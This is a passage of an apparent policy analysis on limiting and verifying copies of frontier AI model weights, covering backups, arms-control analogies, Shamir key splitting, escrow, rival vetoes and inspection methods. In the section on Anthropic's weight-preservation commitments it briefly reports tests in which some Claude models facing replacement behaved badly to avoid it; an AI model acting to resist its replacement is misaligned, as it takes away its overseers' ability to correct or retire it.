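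The developer could still get around a backup cap by running its internal model at more sites. It might put a small server in each of ten cities, send each one a few questions a day and call it a serving replica. To prevent this, the cap would have to set a minimum amount of use for serving replicas or limit the sites where an unreleased model may run. The developer could also avoid the cap by releasing the model, and a cap that encouraged developers to release dangerous models early would do more harm than good.

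### Spare missiles under START I

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem with spare missiles. According to the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, START I, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each. These limits could leave out missiles in storage. Silos were a smaller worry because they can't move and usually take a long time to reload. But a mobile launcher, carried on a truck or a train, could fire, move to a hidden spot, reload and fire again. Each spare missile might then serve as an extra weapon outside the limit on deployed ones.

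Article IV of START I allowed each side at most 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers, including at most 125 for rail launchers. New START, its 2010 successor, dropped this limit. New Paradigms Forum complained in *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* that a Russian launcher could now travel with a reload vehicle and as many extra missiles as Russia liked.

A backup of model weights is like a spare missile, which is useless without a launcher, because the backup needs a machine to run it. START I restricted spare missiles for launchers that could reload quickly. By the same reasoning, a cap on copies would matter most for a state with idle chips and least for one that would need a year to replace its datacentre. The treaty also allowed some spares, which both sides needed for tests and repairs. A cap on copies could likewise allow each side a few backups in case of fires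 or disk failures.

Some of START I's counting rules did not require inspectors to look inside every weapon. The treaty counted each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as 10 warheads, up to a total of 150 bombers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead. A copy cap could similarly count every datacentre able to run the model as one copy, whatever its drives contain. Inspectors would then count large buildings instead of files, but the agreement would limit datacentres rather than copies, and it would not cover a copy on a drive in a bank vault.

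Like the comparison with the ABM Treaty, this one is weakest on speed, because a file can be copied in minutes while a missile takes months to build.

### Promises to keep weights

Some owners have good reasons to keep copies, unrelated to racing. *Sovereign by necessity* recommends that countries that depend on foreign AI and could lose access to it keep the weights they have obtained lawfully, and the capacity to run them, because a government might restrict a download site. A small worldwide cap would force these countries to compete with the model's developer and with each other for the permitted copies.

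In November 2025, the American developer Anthropic committed in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons were that some users value particular models and that researchers can still learn from old ones. It also cited fictional tests in which some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse behaved badly to avoid it, and the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under these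 commitments.

Whether a copy limit conflicts with Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights depends on whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole company. Anthropic didn't say how many copies it would keep or where, so one encrypted drive per model would be enough. A limit of two copies per model would therefore be compatible with the promise, but a limit of ten copies across all of a company's models would eventually conflict with it, because the number of retired models keeps growing. A duty to delete a dangerous model would also contradict the promise, even if the model was never released, provided it had seen significant internal use. A treaty could exempt one sealed copy, perhaps held by a third party, but the dangerous model would then still exist.

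### Withdrawing a dangerous model

Another reason to keep few copies would apply even to a state with no rivals. If a model turns out to be dangerous, its owner may want to withdraw it, which means finding every copy. Suppose each copy independently has a 5% chance of escaping the search. The chance that at least one remains is then 14% with three copies and 64% with 20.

The number of people who control the copies matters more than these figures suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix everywhere, whereas nobody can recall open weights once downloaded. A company that controls 20 datacentres can update them all in one operation. Three offline drives in three countries may be harder to withdraw, because somebody has to go to each vault and the local government has to cooperate.

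Barnett similarly distinguishes sharing weights with a limited group from posting them publicly. In the first case, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading, but it would be extremely difficult to check that nobody had made another copy. Even a developer that had deleted every file it held might be unable to prove to another state that no copies remained, since someone could have extracted the weights during training. He concludes that governments would do far better to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models than to rely on deleting them.

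Keeping few copies therefore helps an owner who wants to withdraw its own model more than it helps a rival who wants proof that the model is gone. A company that withdraws a faulty model will usually want to restore the previous version, so it also needs a safe copy of that version, even if it keeps very few copies of the new one.

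## Escrowed backups and split keys

An agreement could limit who can open a backup instead of how many copies exist. The owner encrypts the weights, stores the encrypted file in as many places as it likes, and guards the key. The owner then faces the tradeoff described earlier, now between the risk of losing the only copy of the key and the risk that thieves steal a spare.

With escrow, a third party stores the backup or its key and releases it only under agreed conditions. A single escrow agent can still lose the key, sell it or refuse to hand it over. Splitting the key among several holders prevents any one of them from opening the backup alone, and can keep the backup recoverable if one share is lost.

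### How to split a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) quotes a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. The paper solves the general problem with school algebra.

His method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

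f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 17

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 19 becomes 2. Each holder gets one point on the line as a share. The first three shares are (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), and a fourth would be (4, 2).

The holders of (1, 10) and (2, 13) can see that the line rises by 3 each time x increases by 1, so its value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

A holder with only the share (1, 10) knows that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If the secret were 12, the slope would be 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which also leaves a remainder of 10. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random from all 17 values, so the holder can't rule out any secret. With ordinary arithmetic and a slope of zero or more, the holder would know that the secret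 was no greater than 10.

To require k holders instead of two, the dealer uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients:

f(x) = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Any k points determine the curve, but a thief with only k − 1 points finds every possible secret equally likely, no matter how much computing power they have. For a real 256-bit key, the dealer replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key. Each share is then roughly 32 bytes, about as long as the key, and fits on a smart card.

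In a "3-of-5" split, any three of five shares rebuild the key. If the owner loses two shares and a spy copies two of the remaining three, the owner can still rebuild the key but the spy can't. Shamir also points out that the dealer can issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new random curve. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so if the holders replace theirs every year, a spy who steals one share a year never collects three that work together.

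### Splitting the key and splitting the file

Splitting a key is different from cutting the file into coded pieces, such as the ten described earlier, any three of which rebuild the file. Shamir's method could hide the whole file instead of just the key, but every share would then be as large as the file. Five shares of Mistral's Large 4 at 16 bits would take up 10.5 TB.

An owner can use both techniques by encrypting the weights, spreading the encrypted file over ten sites in coded pieces, and splitting only the key into shares. The file then survives the loss of any seven sites, and a thief who collects all ten pieces still needs enough shares of the key to decrypt the weights.

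Another approach gives each party part of the unencrypted model. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much training someone would need to replace the missing part, given the rest of the model and the training data or a simulator. They used image classifiers and systems trained to play video games. Replacing the missing part was harder for the game-playing systems, and the difficulty depended more on the type of the missing parameters and their place in the network than on their number. The method might suit models that are very expensive to train, but it protects a backup less well than encryption does, because a thief could replace missing parameters through training but couldn't replace a missing key that way.

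### Comparing thresholds

The earlier illustrative risks also work for shares. Suppose an attack destroys each share with probability 0.4, a thief steals each one in a given year with probability 0.1, and all these events are independent. Suppose too that the encrypted file survives and that the thief can get hold of it. If p is the chance of losing a share, the chance that at least k of n shares survive is

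Σ C(n, i)(1 − p)ⁱpⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i shares out of n. For a 2-of-5 key, it is easier to subtract the failures. The attack destroys all five shares with probability 0.01 and leaves exactly one with probability 0.08, so the key survives with probability 0.91.

| Arrangement | Chance that the backup survives an attack | Chance that a thief can read it within a year |
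|---|---|---|
| One full, unencrypted copy | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2-of-5 key | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 3-of-5 key | 0.68 | 0.009 |
| 3-of-7 key | 0.90 | 0.026 |
| 5-of-5 key | 0.08 | 0.00001 |

Both the 2-of-5 and the 3-of-5 keys do better than a full copy on theft risk and survival. Raising the threshold from two to three cuts the theft risk by about 90% but makes the backup much easier to destroy. Adding holders can partly offset this. A 3-of-7 key survives almost as often as a 2-of-5 key, with a third of the theft risk. If every holder has to agree, as with a 5-of-5 key, the backup is almost impossible to steal but very likely to be lost.

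If the owner's working copy at the original site faces the same risks, adding a 3-of-5 split-key backup gives an 87% chance that the model survives and a yearly theft risk of about 11%, compared with 84% and 19% for a second full copy. A split key therefore helps the owner but makes deterrence by sabotage harder, because the backup is hard for a rival to destroy or steal. That changes only if someone outside the owner's control holds enough shares to block a restoration.

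### Who could hold the shares

The simplest option is to split the key among departments of one company. If the security, legal and research teams each hold a share in a different city, one bribed employee can't open the backup, and the holders can combine their shares within hours. But they all work for the same chief executive and usually have to obey the same government, so to a rival this is no different from an ordinary, well-secured backup.

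Allied governments would be more independent. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries develop AGI together. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. The aim is to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. The note presents this as a rough proposal that depends on technical feasibility. A footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's method.

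The proposal names nine likely founders. If each held one share and two-thirds of the shares were needed to open the weights, six allies could do so without the United States, which would probably refuse to join on those terms. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to block any major decision. Shamir's method can provide the same veto by giving it extra shares. For example, the United States could hold four shares and the other eight founders one each, with nine shares needed to open the weights. The eight couldn't then open them alone, and the United States would need five of the others to join it.

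This arrangement restricts access to the weights more than it protects them from loss. If an attack destroyed each of nine equal shares with probability 0.4, at least six would survive only 48% of the time, compared with 60% for a single full copy facing the same risk. An attack on all nine countries is unlikely, though, and each government could keep a spare of its own share.

A neutral body, such as an international agency or a commercial escrow firm, could hold the key and check whether the conditions for release had been met. But it would depend on its host country and could abuse its position. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) considers a similar choice about who should control access to the identities of people behind AI agents in China. It concedes that splitting control among several holders resists abuse better than giving it to one state authority, and it advises against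 escrow where courts can't be shown to restrain that authority. An agency holding model weights for rival states would have no court to restrain it, so the argument for several holders is at least as strong.

Somebody also has to decide when the conditions are met. A computer could release the key automatically once a named inspectorate reported that a datacentre had burned down. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a system can confirm where a report came from, not that it is correct. The owner would still depend on the inspectors' judgement to get its model back.

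### Giving the rival a veto

A treaty could also split the key into two shares, both needed to decrypt the backup. The owner would keep one share and the rival the other, and each would make protected spares of its own. The rival couldn't read the weights by itself, but the owner would need the rival's consent to restore them.

If a fire destroyed the working copies, inspectors could confirm the cause, the rival could release its share, and the owner could restore the model in the usual three days. If the rival's hackers deleted them, the rival could withhold its share, and the owner would need four months to retrain. In the earlier example, backups cut the success rate of sabotage from 95% to 66.5%, too low for denial alone to deter. The rival's veto would restore the rate to 95% while protecting the owner against accidents. Of all the arrangements for backups, this one comes closest to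 what supporters of MAIM would want.

The rival's veto could be temporary. If retraining takes four months, the rival gains little by withholding its share for longer than that. The treaty could have a neutral body hold a spare copy of the share and release it automatically after four months. This would prevent the permanent loss of a model that the owner could no longer retrain, perhaps because it had lost the training data.

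The owner has strong reasons to resist these arrangements, because during an attack it would have to ask the likely attacker for permission to recover. The attacker could demand concessions, claim to have lost its share, or keep asking for more evidence about the cause. Leaders who foresaw this would want a secret copy of the weights outside the escrow. The veto therefore works only if the rival can be confident that no such copy exists.

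States have not tried this with model weights, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a related problem: who should approve changes to rules that states have agreed on and that security processors built into AI chips would enforce. Under majority voting, other states could band together to outvote a major power, so the major powers would probably insist on vetoes. But if the rules expire and every power has to approve new ones, any power can gain leverage over the others by threatening to let the rules lapse.

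Their most worrying case is a state that has secretly disabled the controls on its own chips and then refuses to approve new rules, which shuts down everyone else's chips. The equivalent danger for backups is a state that has hidden a readable copy of its own model. Unlike an honest state, it can sabotage its rival and withhold its share of the key without fearing the same refusal in return.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the powers extend the existing rules, or letting chips revert to stricter rules that still allow most ordinary uses. A backup treaty could adapt the second idea by letting the owner restore an older model freely but requiring the rival's consent to restore the newest. A company could then keep serving its customers after an attack, while its most advanced project remained vulnerable.

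They also consider keeping the veto on purpose, so that AI development continues only if every major power consents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses chips that need several parties' approval to start a frontier training run, which it calls "akin to distributing a veto". Such a veto would act before the dangerous model existed, so it would constrain a racing state more than a veto over backups would.

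### Lost shares and collusion

Losing a key share has the same effect as refusing to provide it. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, had to cancel an election because one of three trustees had lost his key. The system needed all three keys to decrypt the votes, so nobody could read the result. Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the association decided to rerun the election with a 2-of-3 threshold.

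If each of the three trustees has a 5% chance of losing a key, the group fails 14% of the time when it needs all three keys and 0.7% of the time when it needs only two. But the association had required all three to prevent any two trustees from colluding, which the new threshold makes possible.

Refusals can be more common than losses when governments hold the shares. In the earlier comparison, a 3-of-5 key survives an attack 68% of the time. If each holder also has a 20% chance of refusing, the owner can restore the model only 46% of the time. That figure assumes holders decide independently, which is unlikely because the same crisis that leads one ally to refuse may frighten the others.

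Collusion between key holders is hard to detect. If any two of five shares can rebuild the key, two holders can copy and combine theirs to open a stolen backup, and nothing changes on the owner's systems. The number of independent parties needed may also be smaller than it looks. A government that controls two of the five holders can rebuild the key without anyone else's help.

### Creating the key jointly

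LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* describes the standard form of Shamir's scheme, in which one dealer hands out all the shares. The dealer knows the secret and could keep it. An owner acting as dealer could therefore bypass the rival's veto, and an escrow agent acting as dealer could open the backup alone.

Joint key generation needs no dealer. Suppose an owner, a rival and a neutral body want a 2-of-3 key. The owner secretly chooses the line 5 + 2x and the rival secretly chooses 2 + x, again modulo 17. The owner and the rival each send every holder the value of their line at that holder's number, and each holder adds the two values.

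| Holder | From the owner's line | From the rival's line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the owner | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 2, the rival | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 3, the neutral body | 11 | 5 | 16 |

These are the same shares as before, because the two lines add up to 7 + 3x. The secret is still 7, but the owner knows only its own 5 and the rival only its own 2. In a real system, the neutral body would contribute a line too. The holders would also need proof that each party's values all came from a single line, since one false value could make the shares useless.

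Shoup (2025) published a simple way to send such shares encrypted while letting others check them. It suits committees of up to about 13 members that only occasionally create a key or replace their shares. A weights escrow among nine governments would fit within those limits.

The theory and the standards are less settled than the basic algebra. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) found that researchers still use different definitions of security for decryption by several parties. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited designers to submit methods for splitting cryptographic tasks, including key generation. In October, NIST was still holding preview talks and had not confirmed deadlines for full submissions. Public analysis will follow those submissions. According to the call, the process will produce reference material rather than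 a finished standard.

Joint generation also leaves the largest gap open, because it protects everyone against a dishonest dealer but doesn't protect the rival against a dishonest owner. The holders would normally create a pair of keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt and a private one that exists only as shares. To make the backup, the owner encrypts the weights with a temporary key, encrypts that key with the public one, and is supposed to erase the temporary key. The owner can keep the temporary key, or copy the weights themselves, which are readable at the original site whenever the model runs.

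### Restoring the model in secure hardware

Restoring a backup can permanently undo the key split. If the holders send their shares to the owner's ordinary computer, the owner gets the whole key and can open every other copy of the same encrypted file. The holders then need a new key for future backups, and they can't take back the restored weights.

Secure hardware could limit the exposure. The holders would send their shares to a protected part of a machine only after that part had produced a signed measurement of its software, which is called attestation. It would rebuild the key inside the machine and load the weights without revealing either to the owner. NVIDIA's recent Blackwell chips have many of the necessary features. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), they protect the weights in memory and on the links between chips,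 and release their session keys only after attestation succeeds.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described using such hardware for shared control of a model as hypothetical. Part of the idea has since worked in a small trial, reported in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested an Anthropic model on confidential biology questions inside a secure enclave. The institute couldn't see the weights, Anthropic couldn't see the questions, and each could refuse any computation. The test took under two hours once both sides had loaded their files, but the setup still had to be scaled up for the largest models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists this kind of protection as not yet put into practice, and says it must cover everything from the user's prompt to the final output.

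Physical attacks are still the weak point. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that reads encrypted data as it passes between a processor and its memory. It uses a device soldered to the memory module, and the device's parts cost under $1,000 according to SecurityWeek. The attack works against the latest secure systems from Intel and AMD, and NVIDIA's protection for AI chips relies on those systems. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that the technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type.

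That position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's physical security but not its software. It is a serious problem for a rival's veto, because the owner would have the machines in its own datacentre and a strong motive to open them. The key holders could insist on restoring the model at a site they guard together, but the owner would then have to run its recovered model where its rival could watch.

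### Software escrow and dual-key missiles

Companies have used escrow for software for decades. A bank that depends on a small supplier may ask it to deposit the program's source code with an escrow agent, who hands the code over if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The deposit may be old or incomplete, so some customers pay the agent to test it by building the program. An escrowed model would need a similar test, since an encrypted file could contain an outdated model or random numbers. But a full test requires decrypting the weights, which exposes them to theft each time.

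The two sides may also disagree about whether the conditions for release have been met. A bank can usually keep using the old program during the dispute, but a state whose model has just been wiped in a crisis can't wait for a court. A weights escrow would therefore need a much faster way to settle the question.

The dual-key arrangements of the Cold War are a closer precedent for the rival's veto. From the late 1950s until 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor nuclear missiles based in Britain. A British officer and an American officer each had a key, and a launch required both, so neither government had sole control of the missiles.

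The two governments were allies, however, and both wanted the missiles to work. Each also had people at every site who could see what the other was doing. Withholding a key was also safe, because the missile would have stayed on the ground if the American officer had refused to turn his. But if a rival withholds its share after an attack, the owner goes without its model until it can train another.

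## Whether a limit on copies could be verified

A state that promises to keep only two copies of a model has to convince its rival that the declared copies are genuine and that it has no others. Inspectors could check the declared copies fairly well, but showing that no other copy exists is far harder and may be impossible.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, attributes this difference to an uneven burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it needs a great deal of evidence to show that it lacks one, and even then it may not convince anyone. Arms inspectors therefore work mainly from declarations. They check each declared site and object, and look separately for anything the state left out.

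### Checking the declared copies

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. A common type is 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the file. When a state declares a model, it calculates the hash of the weights and gives that hash to its rival, who can't use it to work out the weights. Months later, an inspector can watch a machine hash the file on a declared drive. If the new hash matches the original, the drive holds the declared file, bit for bit.

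*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, presents a draft design for checking AI agreements between hostile states and invites criticism of it. The design relies heavily on hashes. One of its sample rules would require developers to give an independent body the hash of every training checkpoint, without revealing the checkpoints themselves.

Encrypted backups are harder to check because, as with escrowed models, someone has to decrypt the file to confirm what it contains, and neither side will trust the other's machine to do it. Cankaya proposes using at least three small computer clusters in a guarded room at the owner's datacentre. The owner trusts one, the rival trusts another, and a third party supplies another. Every cluster receives the same data, and no result leaves the room unless the clusters' outputs match.

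Inspectors would also visit the vaults to count drives, attach seals and install cameras. The rules for such visits can be very detailed. For example, the verification protocol for START I ran to about 500 pages. Harack and colleagues think visits to AI sites should be easier to accept than visits to missile bases, because a person walking through a datacentre sees little beyond the layout, machines and cables. They advise states to keep AI equipment away from military sites so that inspectors don't see anything more sensitive.

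Random checks are better at detecting secret training than undeclared copies of model weights. Cankaya calculates that if 1% of a state's records are false, 300 random checks will catch at least one false record 95% of the time. Secret training would leave traces in many records, but an extra copy needs only one drive. If that drive is one of 10,000 in a datacentre, examining 300 at random will find it only 3% of the time.

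Hardware attestation could confirm that a declared server runs the declared model, but a state that extracts the chip's signing key can forge the signed reports. The manufacturer could also have built a flaw into the chip. Cankaya cites researchers who hid one by altering the chemical treatment of a chip's existing parts, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The draft therefore treats any chip made abroad as untrustworthy, even after an inspection. Attestation also can't detect an unplugged drive in a vault, because the drive isn't running anything.

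### Proving that a drive is empty

Inspectors may need to confirm that a copy is gone, for example when a state closes a vault to stay within its cap. Deleting a file often leaves the data in place until something overwrites it, and the owner's software could falsely report that the drive is empty. A proof of secure erasure avoids relying on that software by filling the drive with other data.

Suppose the drive holds 4 TB. The inspector uses a secret key to generate 4 TB of random-looking data and writes it to the drive, which takes about five and a half hours at 200 megabytes a second. The owner can't find any pattern in the data, so can't compress it to make room for anything else. The inspector then requests the bytes at randomly chosen positions and checks them against the data the key generates. A drive that has stored all 4 TB can return the correct bytes every time, and has no space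 left for the weights.

If the owner secretly keeps a share f of the drive for the weights, the rest of the drive can hold only 1 − f of the inspector's data. The chance of answering k questions correctly is then about

(1 − f)ᵏ

Mistral's Large 4 at 16 bits would take up just over half the drive, so an owner who kept it would have about a one in 1,700 chance of passing ten questions. The 4-bit version would take up 13% of the drive, and an owner who kept it would have a 24% chance of passing ten questions but less than a one in a million chance of passing 100.

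The inspector must also check that the data comes from the drive itself, since another machine could store part of it and supply it on request. Timing can expose this for fast memory, because a server reads its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond but takes one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. A hard drive takes thousands of microseconds to find data, which would hide the extra delay, so the inspector should disconnect the drive from all other machines. A drive may also have more capacity than its label states. Cankaya lists leftover space in flash storage among the unsolved problems, and describes the first experiments on wiping AI servers in this way as early work.

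Shredding a single backup drive in front of the inspector is simpler than proving it was erased, and the drive costs little to replace. Erasure proofs are more useful for AI servers, which are too expensive to destroy. Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes to fill the working memory of a large group of servers and hours to fill their built-in flash drives.

Shredding a drive or proving that it has been erased shows only that this one device no longer holds the weights. If staff had already copied them to a second drive, destroying or erasing the first would not reveal the copy. Harack and colleagues, like Barnett, consider it extremely difficult to show convincingly that nobody has copied a set of data.

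### Copies that nobody declared

Under the ABM Treaty, each side watched for large radars, which take years to build and which satellites can photograph. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty. According to Harack and colleagues, the superpowers verified all their nuclear arms agreements before 1987 without on-site inspections, using satellites and other means of their own.

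Inspectors cannot count copies of model weights the way they count missiles. Missiles come from factories, so inspectors can count them as they leave and compare the total with what the state declares. Weights can be copied onto an ordinary drive, and the world has a vast supply of those. The drive is small and silent, and it looks the same whether it holds model weights or payroll records. Each copy is as good as the original and can be copied again.

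A hidden copy also matters more than a hidden missile. A side that hid 16 missiles beyond START I's limit of 1,600 launchers would have exceeded it by 1%, but one hidden copy is enough to restore the whole model. The table assumes an attacker knows the declared sites and has a 0.8 chance of destroying each, but a 0.05 chance of destroying a copy it hasn't found. Both probabilities are illustrative.

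| Declared copies | Chance that the model survives if the state is honest | The same, with one hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

A hidden copy makes a cap of any size almost irrelevant. It helps a cheating state most under the strictest cap, raising the chance of survival by 76 percentage points when the limit is one copy and by 31 points when it is five. An honest state gets little credit for complying, because a careful rival has to assume that a hidden copy exists.

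States sometimes sign agreements they can't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. They considered chemical weapons more useful in war, so they wanted a way to verify a ban before agreeing to one, which took decades. A copy cap meant to prevent theft could work as an unverified promise, since an owner that keeps fewer copies is safer from theft even if its rival cheats. A cap meant to keep states vulnerable is more like the chemical weapons ban, because a state that complies alone is at a disadvantage.

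Inspectors would have a better chance with a model trained after the agreement began, in a datacentre they had watched from the start. In Cankaya's design, guards and cameras record who enters and what equipment they touch. Network taps copy the traffic on the datacentre's links, hash it and send the hashes to the rival. The owner keeps the traffic, and the rival can later demand random pieces of it for checking in the guarded room. If the owner had disguised stolen weights as answers to customers, the clusters would get different answers when they reran the requests.

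The draft also considers signals that bypass the network, such as radio waves and fluctuations in the power supply. It aims to limit these signals rather than eliminate them, and argues that engineers could probably keep them below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, even the 4-bit version of Large 4 would take 133 years to transmit. These measures can't account for weights that left before the monitoring began. They also have to allow for authorised backups, and inspectors would need to follow each backup drive to its vault and guard it for as long as the agreement lasted.

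### What the verification proposals cover

Researchers have mostly studied how to check states' use of AI chips, and they discuss stored weights mainly as part of that problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose the most systematic scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide verification into confirming that declared uses of computing follow the rules and showing that no undeclared uses exist, whether in secret work at known datacentres, in hidden datacentres, or on large scattered collections of chips. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

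They propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The first two columns of the table summarise the layers. The last column is an inference about how each would apply to a backup drive.

| Layer | What it checks | What it could reveal about a stored backup |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The work each chip does | Nothing until someone loads the backup |
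| Network taps | Data passing between chips | A transfer over a monitored link |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for the computing | Nothing, because a stored drive uses no power |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | A hidden copy, if someone who knows reports it |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what people say | The same, if someone lies badly |
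| National intelligence | Anything an agency can find out | A vault, if an agency finds it |

The three technical layers are the most precise for monitoring computing, but they are almost useless for detecting a copy on an offline drive. Baker and colleagues also warn that states could probably get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

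Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about chips. They think that with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development and use in datacentres within a few years. This would require special monitoring hardware and a datacentre that both sides had checked. They think detailed rules for AI in weapons would be much harder to verify, and they consider controlling hardware more practical than controlling data or algorithms.

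Work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes closer to the question of copies. Scher and Thiergart mainly aimed to locate chips, rule out large training runs and confirm the results of model tests, but their suggestion of confining the weights to a few monitored sites would also limit copies. MIRI's *Summary* of their report, published in March 2026, says that monitoring every deployed copy might be feasible if developers can protect the weights from theft at those sites. The suggestion depends on the weights staying at those sites and includes no way to search for copies that have left.

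Cankaya's erasure tests apply directly to stored data, but in the draft they are an optional addition to monitoring computation. The clusters in the guarded room also need the exact weights to repeat the owner's calculations, so checking the model creates several more copies of it, at least one of them on a machine that the rival built. A cap on copies would need an exemption for these. The draft calls for extreme caution in guarding the room, since a leak of even a few bits could matter.

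### Counting chips instead

A backup is useless without chips to run it, so states could limit or monitor chips instead of backups. Inspectors can track advanced chips more easily because few companies make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. MIRI recommends tracking chips from the factory, or from a count at each declared site, rather than looking for secret datacentres.

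Datacentres could then practise compute accounting, in which they log what their chips do and inspectors confirm enough of the log to show that too little computing is left over for a violation. For example, a datacentre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 98% of them, 144,000 remain unexplained. A four-month training run on all 10,000 chips takes about 29 million chip-hours, so the unexplained hours are far too few to hide one. But a model that needs 64 chips, like Moonshot's Kimi K3, uses about 46,000 chip-hours in a month, so the unexplained hours could keep three restored copies running all month.

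Compute limits are therefore a good substitute for a copy cap only against uses of a backup that need many chips. A state would need thousands of chips for months to resume a frontier training run from a saved checkpoint, or to run thousands of copies of its model on AI research, and Baker and colleagues' scheme covers work on that scale. But a state that only wants one restored model to advise its generals could run it on a few dozen unmonitored chips.

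One of Scher and Thiergart's suggestions is to put chips in groups of about 128, with fast links within each group but only a slow link to the outside. A group could answer text requests, because text takes up very little data, but many groups couldn't efficiently train a model together because they would have to exchange far more. Loading a backup of the weights over the slow link could also take months, so staff would have to carry it in on a drive, past the inspectors' cameras.

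Compute limits also have gaps. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result, so a limit that is strict today may be loose in a few years. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to spread training across many small datacentres, in which case inspectors would have to watch small sites as well as large ones. Chips already smuggled would be missing from the count.

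A state might also expel the inspectors after an attack on its datacentres, when inspections matter most, and gather its remaining chips to restore the model. The rival would at least notice, because the hashes from the network taps would stop arriving. It could then decide whether to attack the chips again, whereas it couldn't attack a drive it had never found.

### Inspections that help an attacker

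An agreement may fail because any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance also reveals enough to help an attacker. Harack and colleagues take this trade-off between transparency and security from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. The trade-off is less severe when an inspection reveals only the fact it is meant to verify, or when the other side's spies already know the rest.

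A list of backup sites is close to the worst case for disclosure, because an attacker could use the same addresses that inspectors need. In the earlier example, declaring three sites reduced the chance that at least one copy would survive an attack from 94% to 49%. If there is a 10% chance of a major attack each year, disclosure adds about 4.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of losing every copy. A state should accept this added risk only if the agreement's value to it outweighs the risk.

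Under MAIM, this exposure is arguably the agreement's purpose. Karl Mueller discusses deliberate vulnerability as one way to reassure a rival in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He points out that a state can't fully protect its AI projects and also leave them exposed enough to reassure a rival. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough, since it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

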